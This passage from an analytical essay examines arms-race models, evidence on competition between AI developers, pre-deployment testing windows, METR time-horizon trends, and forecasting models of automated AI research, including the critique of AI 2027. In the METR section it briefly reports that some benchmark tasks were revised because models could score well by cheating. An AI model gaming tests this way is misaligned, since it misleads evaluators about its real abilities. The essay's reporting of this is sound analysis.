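If k and l are 0.1, a and b are 0.2, and both grievances are 10, each country's arms settle at 100. If k and l rise to 0.3, both arsenals grow without limit, eventually by about 10% a year. In general, the arsenals grow without limit when kl is larger than ab.

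Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model. But suppose the two countries are alike and always have equal arms. The first equation then becomes

dx/dt = (k − a)x + g,

and the data can determine only the difference between reaction and fatigue. A country that ignores its rival (k = 0), but whose own arms industry pushes spending up by 10% a year, follows the same curve. The infection and recovery rates in the early epidemic had the same problem. Smith adds that both countries might also be responding to a third.

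To tell these explanations apart, an analyst must find periods when one country's arms changed for reasons unrelated to the other country, then check whether the other country followed. Analysts attempt this with regressions on yearly spending. If the racing models are right, the regressions should show positive reaction coefficients that stay roughly constant over time.

Past arms races mostly don't support the racing models. *Arms Race Modeling*, an analysis of twelve supposed arms races, found that the two sides' spending was independent in most cases. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, describe earlier attempts to estimate Richardson's model as generally unsuccessful. They found a long-run statistical link between Greek and Turkish spending, but not of the kind Richardson's equations imply. According to Smith, Indian and Pakistani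 spending from 1962 to 1997 gave more evidence of a stable reaction, but the relation seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

These failures don't prove that rivals ignore each other. Last year's spending predicts this year's so well that it leaves little for a rival's spending to explain, and the estimates change with the analyst's choice of exchange rate, arms measure and control variables. An analyst whose regression fails can blame one of these choices and keep the theory, or try alternatives until the results support it. Richardson's coefficients also have no fixed meaning. Smith points out that the coefficient *a* could represent fatigue, the speed at which a country moves towards its desired level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia.

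Sometimes other evidence shows that a country was reacting to its rivals. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Even so, Britain might not have reacted the same way ten years later. The racing models for AI usually hold enmity and the value of winning fixed throughout the race, but the Indian and Pakistani data suggest that a new technology can change how rivals respond.

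Smith also notes that Richardson's equations prompted far more empirical work than game theory did. Papers that model an arms race as a game tend to illustrate their mathematics with historical examples instead of testing it.

### Hard disk drives

Commercial races can leave better records. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch hard disk drives in the 1980s, and 3.5-inch drives replaced them in the 1990s. Makers of the old drives had a reason to introduce the new ones first, because doing so could discourage newcomers. Economists call this preemption, and it is a form of racing. But the new drives would also take sales from these companies' old ones, an effect called cannibalization.

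*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these forces by estimating a mechanistic model. Its data came from an industry publication that recorded the world's manufacturers, their products and their major decisions each year, as well as average prices and total sales for each type of drive. Igami (2013), an earlier draft of the paper, assembled 1,378 yearly firm records from this publication. The estimation uses the 259 records that cover the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998.

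The first of three steps uses prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would replace an old drive with a new one, which determines how strong cannibalization is. The second assumes that each firm chose its output to maximize profit, and works out what production costs would make the observed output the most profitable choice. Together, these two steps give the profit a firm would make with any number of competitors of each type.

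The final step uses the timing of firms' decisions to estimate what it cost them to introduce the new drive or enter the industry. Each year, a maker of old drives could leave the industry, continue as before or pay a one-off cost to introduce the new drive, while a potential newcomer could pay to enter or give up. Because nobody observed these one-off costs, Igami searched for the values that made the firms' actual decisions most likely, assuming each firm weighed its future profits. If a firm waited although the new drive would have been very profitable, the estimated cost of introducing it is high.

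Igami could then remove one force at a time from the model and simulate the industry again. Established firms turned out to have strong preemptive motives and lower innovation costs than newcomers, but they innovated later. Cannibalization explained at least 57% of the gap between the two groups (51% in the draft). So a strong motive to race can be outweighed by another motive. The AI racing models in the previous section leave out cannibalization, although a new AI model also takes customers from its developer's old one.

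The result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Firms in the model predict their rivals' behaviour correctly, apart from random differences in cost, and know how demand and production costs will develop. The model therefore assumes that firms react to each other, so it can be used to calculate how much these reactions matter but not to test whether they occur. In some situations it also has several equilibria, and Igami used the first one the computer reached.

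The estimation was possible because the race was over and had a clear event that could be dated, the first shipment of a 3.5-inch drive. There were also enough firms to compare, and the records included potential entrants that had announced a product but never shipped it. Arms races have longer records, but they usually involve only two countries and have no agreed finish.

### What the data on AI developers can support

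Release dates are the easiest data to find. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 releases by five leading developers and 36 by others, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives dates for 47 models, with performance scores where they exist. Both use the dates to study how financial markets react.

Researchers also measure how far followers trail leaders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

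To use a lead measured in months in a racing model, a modeller would need to know how much time precautions add. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 1 equals everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them saves a company two months, a four-month lead counts as 2, and the leader can be completely safe and still win. If it saves eight months, the same lead counts as 0.5, and with an enmity of 1 the leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

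There is little public data on how long outside testers get with new models before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists only cases where someone published a duration. METR had 7 days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute had 8 days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. An AI model helped compile the list, which was then spot-checked.

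Some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to test AI systems, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Competition could be the reason, but the figures can't establish that because they come from different testers doing different work. The figures also exclude the companies' own testing, which may be most of the testing done.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) seems to come closest to testing a model of competition against data on AI developers. In the model, developers divide their investment between abilities such as coding and mathematics, and each wants to beat its rivals in head-to-head comparisons. If investment has diminishing returns, developers that are behind can catch up. The data come from LM Arena, a leaderboard that rates AI models by which answers people prefer. Raman and colleagues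 studied 106 occasions when one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model.

Developers improved most in the categories where they had been furthest behind, and they seem mostly to have been fixing their own weaknesses. When the gap to the best rival in a category was 10 points larger, the next model improved by 4.8 points more. This pattern alone doesn't show that developers were reacting to competition, because a gap can be large when the rival is strong or when the developer's own model is weak. Raman and colleagues separated the two and found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger next model. For a rival 10 points stronger, the next model was 0.8 points weaker, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way.

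This result doesn't rule out a race. The regression removes changes that affect all developers and categories in the same quarter, so if every company sped up in every category because its rivals had, the estimate would miss most of that response. Raman and colleagues also say they looked for patterns like those in their model and did not test its assumptions directly. Their data contain nothing on safety.

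The field became more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026, as the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked AI model fell by 53%. The racing models disagree about whether closer contests are always more dangerous, and we can't tell from a narrowing gap which of them is right unless someone also measures precautions.

Other models take their numbers from elsewhere. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calibrates its model of a race between AI companies as an illustration. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of when to release an AI system, uses estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models and tries a range of values for the companies' costs, which outsiders can't observe.

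### When two companies release at once

Companies now release models so often that many releases will fall within days of each other by chance, so close timing alone doesn't show that one company was responding to another. Raman and colleagues studied changes in which model was top-rated, 60 of which took place in 2025. If those 60 had fallen on random days, with no developer reacting to another, about two-thirds would have been followed within a week by a change from another developer.

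Companies may also be responding to the same thing, such as a new generation of chips or a published training method, rather than to each other, just as two countries may both be arming against a third. A model also takes far longer to build than to launch. METR received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August. A rival's launch in late July could have changed the release date or the final adjustments, but it couldn't have been the reason OpenAI built the model.

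The release date still matters for the racing models, because a company that brings it forward may cut testing short. But outsiders see only the final date. To tell whether a company reacted to a rival's announcement, they would also need to know what date it had planned before the announcement and how much testing it had intended to do.

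## How well have fitted trends predicted AI capabilities?

Researchers have much better data on what AI models can do than on how their developers compete. Developers and outside evaluators run new models on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and the scores go back years. The best-known trend fitted to such scores comes from the evaluator METR. It tracks the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes half the time.

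### From test results to a trend line

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated the trend in two steps. The first turns a model's test results into a time horizon. METR hires skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

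p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls with length. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The 50% time horizon averages over very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

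The second step fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date:

log h = a + b × date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals of (log 2)/b. For the leading models from 2019 to March 2025, the interval was about seven months. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, and both fitted much worse. The line is a pure curve, with the release date as its only input.

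### How the first trend has done

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. That month *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report on the subject, put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The seven-month trend gave a horizon nearly four times too short and would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027.

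The trend's exponential form held up better than its seven-month doubling time. A straight line from zero in early 2019 to one hour in March 2025 would have reached only 1.3 hours by November 2026. Kwa and colleagues had also seen signs of faster growth since 2024, with a doubling about every four months. That rate gives 32 hours by November 2026, close to the measured figure. But *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, points out that only six models supported the faster rate. A forecaster in March 2025 had to decide whether the recent data showed a real change in the long-term trend or might just be noise.

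This is not a clean out-of-sample test, because METR changed the tasks along the way. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could get a good score by cheating. The revision changed the estimated doubling time, by an amount that depends on which models the line includes:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
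|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The line became steeper because estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. The estimate for a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the one for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The first row hardly tests the revision because METR did not remeasure models from before 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The set also had few long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest.

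Newer models soon exceeded what the revised set could measure reliably, too. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*), and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The 27-hour figure in the November report comes from new, harder tasks.

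One noisy measurement can make a good forecast look bad. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The forecast was 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of less than 40. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 made this seem far too low. By November the measured horizon was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though on different tasks.

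Expectations of a slowdown have been less accurate so far. *METR Time Horizons* predicted, as a best guess, that the doubling time, then about 3.5 months, would lengthen in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, would take up much of the spending on computing power, so developers could no longer expand it cheaply. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is still close to 3.5 months.

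### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from only one or two attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

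Such an error doesn't change the slope, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without tilting it. But if 27 hours could really be 12 or 62, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the date at which models reach any given length could be about four months earlier or later. An error that grows with task length would also tilt the line. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

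Another problem is that a doubling may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to be curved instead of assuming a straight line. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally difficult for AI models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of their apparent progress in those years may be an artifact of the scale. This can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which is above that range.

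### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's trend covers tasks that a computer can mostly score, and other kinds of work may follow a different trend. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

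Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with records of how AI companies use their own models. Naam estimates that, at 80% reliability, AI can complete research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on the benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, but would not refute it. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

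Another part of OpenAI's data fits the trend better. *Research acceleration* estimates that in March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend, but it doesn't establish a doubling every 3.6 months.

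### A curve that levels off

Exponential growth in anything physical eventually stops, so the obvious rival to METR's line is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then flattens. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's original horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve can be written as

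h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t is now the release date, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date after which each month adds less than the month before.

The sigmoid's mean squared error on the 15 models was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. The sigmoid put the inflection, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

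At the inflection the exponent is zero, so the curve is at half its ceiling. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which xAI released in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection in June, which makes its ceiling about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last of the 15 models. METR first estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, which was above the ceiling, but the confidence interval started at 110 minutes, so this measurement alone couldn't show that the ceiling had been passed. The interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5 hours, above the ceiling. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, about eight times the ceiling.

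The sigmoid fit much better than METR's line but predicted much worse, partly because it minimized squared errors in minutes, while METR's line minimized squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve gives twice the true horizon for both a 4-minute model and a 200-minute model. The logarithmic measure counts these errors equally. In squared minutes, the first adds 16 to the total and the second adds 40,000, so this measure favors a curve that follows the newest few models closely. The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair and that they measured the error on the same data they had used for fitting.

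The ceiling is also hard to identify from early data. Long before the inflection, the sigmoid is almost exactly

h ≈ K e^(−r t₀) × e^(rt)

Early data from a logistic curve can determine the growth rate r and the combination K e^(−r t₀), but not the ceiling K and the inflection date t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection later by one doubling time barely changes the early part of the curve. The early epidemic data likewise could not determine the infection and recovery rates separately. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic trend, because small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

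Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. The sigmoid's failure supports part of their argument, since the curve had by far the smaller error on past data yet was wrong by a factor of eight within a year.

They also proposed a partly mechanistic model, in which a system's capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning (training to work through a problem step by step before answering). They proved that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing rapidly until the last component levels off, because each new technology takes over as the one before it flattens. When the model was fitted to METR's data, the base component's inflection point fell in November 2024 and the reasoning component's in June 2026.

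That model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Measured horizons have since risen above both projections. The general idea could still be right, since developers might have found a third component. But a model that can explain any continued growth by adding another component is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance what would count as a component. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts on the technology to judge whether another breakthrough is likely.

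### A curve that reaches infinity

The data leave just as much room for acceleration. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes four months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = 16.4 months,

compared with 20 months at a steady pace. The intervals keep shrinking, and the sum of all of them is finite:

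4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

After 40 months the horizon is infinite.

| Month | Steady four-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 96 hours |
| 30 | 180 hours | 9,100 hours |
| 40 | 1,000 hours | Infinite |

After a year, the two differ by about 30%, much less than the uncertainty in a single measured horizon. Even the threefold difference after 20 months would fit inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

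An analyst who doesn't know the true rate would find the curves even harder to tell apart. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted to the first five doublings of the accelerating curve gives a steady doubling time of 3.3 months and accounts for 99.4% of the variation (an R² of 0.994). METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its own line, according to Ge and colleagues. At month 40, when the true curve becomes infinite, the fitted line gives about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work.

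METR's comparison with a hyperbola doesn't rule out acceleration of this kind. In the simplest hyperbola, h = A/(T − t), where T is the date at which the curve becomes infinite, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Data can be strong evidence against acceleration that fast and still be consistent with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

An infinite horizon would mean that a model could succeed half the time at tasks of any length, so the prediction shouldn't be taken literally. Something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow the growth first, and the curve doesn't show when. The choice between steady and shrinking doubling times still matters for models that use the time horizon to forecast automated AI research.

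### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single set of tasks is useful only while models neither fail nearly all of it nor pass nearly all of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study led by Epoch AI, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

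score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the resulting scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives them scores of 54% and 79%. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, it gives them 89% and 93%, so the same difference in capability makes little difference to the score.

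To compare a model evaluated only on old tests with one evaluated only on new tests, the method needs other models evaluated on some of both. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and left out models with three scores or fewer. They also had to fix the scale's zero and unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The zero is arbitrary because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged.

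This fit doesn't use release dates, so steady progress isn't built into it. Even so, the capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also matched their scale to METR's time horizons. By their conversion, the same gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

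One number can't capture everything a model does. Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while some of Google's models showed the reverse. A developer that focused on what the benchmarks measure would also get a higher number without improving as much at other tasks.

Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and called the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. A slowdown in spending on computing power could slow the trend, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Their own backtest shows how a fitted line can miss a change in the trend. A line fitted to data up to September 2024, a cut-off they chose as a hard case, slightly underestimates progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record in that year was a reasoning model, a type that hardly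 existed before the cut-off.

With hindsight, the single break that best fits Ho and colleagues' data is in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Such breaks are hard to detect with confidence, and their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* later found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but warned that it might be limited to work whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

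The drivers may since have changed again. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's version of Epoch's scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

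Whatever the cause, a line fitted to Anthropic's scores up to October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the next year's progress. Even a closely fitted line can't predict a change like this, because the cause of the change is not in the data. A close fit over six years is good evidence that horizons grew by a fairly constant factor each year, and it was enough to rule out linear growth, but R² doesn't indicate whether growth will continue at the same pace.

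## How much mechanism does a forecast of automated AI research need?

If a model includes the feedback from AI to AI research and gets the strength of that feedback roughly right, it might predict an acceleration that a fitted line would miss. Such models vary widely in detail. Three that forecast much the same event have 33, 8 and 3 parameters.

The AI Futures Project released the largest of these models, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.

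### A loop with 33 parameters

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Human programmers and AI agents write the code for experiments, so better agents mean more experiments. Experiments also need computing power, which limits how much extra programming can help. How much a company learns from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The research makes AI software more efficient, but each further gain takes more work because good ideas get harder to find.

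Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power used for training. With more effective compute, AI can do more of the coding and has better research taste, so the next round of research goes faster. Growth in hardware and human staff follows a schedule that the authors set, independent of this feedback loop.

The same equations continue past the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete, and on to superintelligence. This makes it possible to test whether better research taste alone could make progress explosive. In the median case it couldn't, because each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling is faster than the last.

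Some of the parameter values are based on data, and the authors describe the others as intuitive guesses. To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, they originally extrapolated METR's time horizon and guessed how long it would need to be. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wasn't sure whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years.

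The extrapolation also depends on a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much growth in effective compute as the one before. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months,

or simply nT if d is 1. Starting from a horizon of one hour, with T = 4, the waiting times are:

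| Growth factor d | Until a horizon of one work-year (11 doublings) | Until 128 work-years (18 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.92 (the authors' median) | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 3.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.1 | 6.2 years | 15.2 years |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026) estimates that this one factor could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The range is so wide partly because hardware growth is likely to slow, which would delay a late arrival further. Kokotajlo found that replacing the accelerating curve with an exponential, and changing nothing else, moved the date from 2029 to 2034. The measured horizons don't show whether the factor is exactly 1 or slightly below it, because both fit about equally well.

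### The critique of AI 2027

The argument over this factor began with an earlier model. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and supported it with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later replied in detail.

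titotal's main target was the accelerating curve, to which the forecast gave about 45% of its weight. Each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and the model allowed for no uncertainty in the 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would get there on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

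The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This removes the absurd result, but it also means that the two parameters have to change together.

They defended the acceleration itself and said they should have given it more weight. They argue first that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the trend must reach infinity at some finite level of effective compute. They also argue that very long tasks all depend on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. Because both arguments concern very long tasks, they are reasons to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but they don't support a constant 10% from 15 minutes onwards.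 Eli Lifland, another author, estimated the difficulty of each doubling by intuition and found the curve too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

titotal also ran the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a research speed-up from AI of about 0.6, as if AI had slowed researchers down. The authors traced this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the speed-up minus one, but the code interpolated the speed-up itself. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the code gave

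√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06,

while the intended method gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The bug therefore made the model greatly overstate how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder, and fixing it moved the median date nine months later. The authors said they would have noticed the problem if they had run the model backwards before publishing it.

The forecasters preferred a second version of the forecast, which began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks. The write-up showed a logistic curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. They defended adjusting a fit by judgement, but accepted that the write-up could have been clearer and that the RE-Bench step served little purpose. They dropped the step from the next model.

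titotal discovered, too, that a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model. The authors apologized and explained that they had drawn the curve as an illustration. They added that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so new results would have supported it more strongly than they supported the curve in the graph.

The two sides still disagree about how complex the model should be. titotal thought that 11 data points couldn't support a model with so many parameters, and drew six curves that arguably fit the data. Their predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The forecasters liked this demonstration and agreed that simpler is better, other things being equal. But they argued that if they left out a factor they thought important, they would have to allow for it by intuition, which readers couldn't inspect.

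titotal's broader objection was that people were making life decisions based on a model with little theoretical or empirical support. The authors answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI is implicitly assuming that it won't make the degree worthless soon. In their view, a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it doesn't tell a reader how much to trust the date. The authors have since added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

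Corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few from the authors themselves, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

With Lifland's median parameters, the AI Futures Model moved the date again, from January 2027 on the original model's accelerating curve to December 2031. About two of the five years came from lowering AI's modeled effect on research before full automation, which included fixing the bug and allowing for diminishing returns. Another year came from treating computing power for experiments as a separate input, one from slower growth in hardware and staff, and one from new parameter estimates. The authors say improvements to the model changed their views more than new data did.

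### Eight parameters

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and didn't use the time horizon at all. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(log CS − log E)))

S is software efficiency, C is computing power and L is the number of human researchers. The product CS is effective compute. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which f is one half.

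The term L/(1 − f) represents the effect of AI doing a fraction f of the tasks in almost no time. If AI does 40% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 60%, and the work goes 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. At 99%, it goes 100 times as fast. The exponents α and ζ set how much research benefits from extra labour and extra computing power, and β sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

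Labour has little effect on research output in this model. With α = 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 40% to 99% automation multiplies effective labour by 60 but research output by only 60^0.2 ≈ 2.3. The rest of the growth in output has to come from more computing power.

The parameter v sets how fast automation spreads as AI improves. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), which is 4.5 if 1/v is 1.5 and 67 if 1/v is 4.2. Kwa used this range for 1/v, based on other models and on asking colleagues.

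A simplified case shows how much depends on it. Suppose that AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026 and that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, with a factor of 5 from software and 2.6 from hardware. The second equation can be rewritten as

log(f / (1 − f)) = v(log CS − log E),

so the left-hand side rises by v × log 13, or 2.56v, each year. It starts at log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and has to reach log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, a rise of 5.0. With 1/v = 3, this takes

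5.0 × 3 / 2.56 = 5.9 years,

and AI can do 99% of the tasks in late 2031. If 1/v is 1.5, the date is late 2028, and if it is 4.2, early 2034. The starting share matters less. With 1/v = 3, starting from 25% gives August 2032, and starting from 50% gives May 2031.

In the full model, growth in effective compute varies because automation speeds up software research, diminishing returns slow it down, and growth in hardware and staff slows after 2029. Kwa drew all the parameters at random from their ranges and got a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. Only β and 1/v moved the median much. The median is 2034 with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, and reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6.

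Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's main results still hold in a simpler model. This is good evidence that a forecast of the date needs far fewer than 33 parameters, though the two models aren't fully independent because Kwa took some of the parameter ranges from other timelines models. The small model has no separate variable for research taste, so Kwa doesn't use it to forecast how quickly superintelligence would follow.

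### Three parameters

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project's team also had doubts about the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how fast the trend accelerates.

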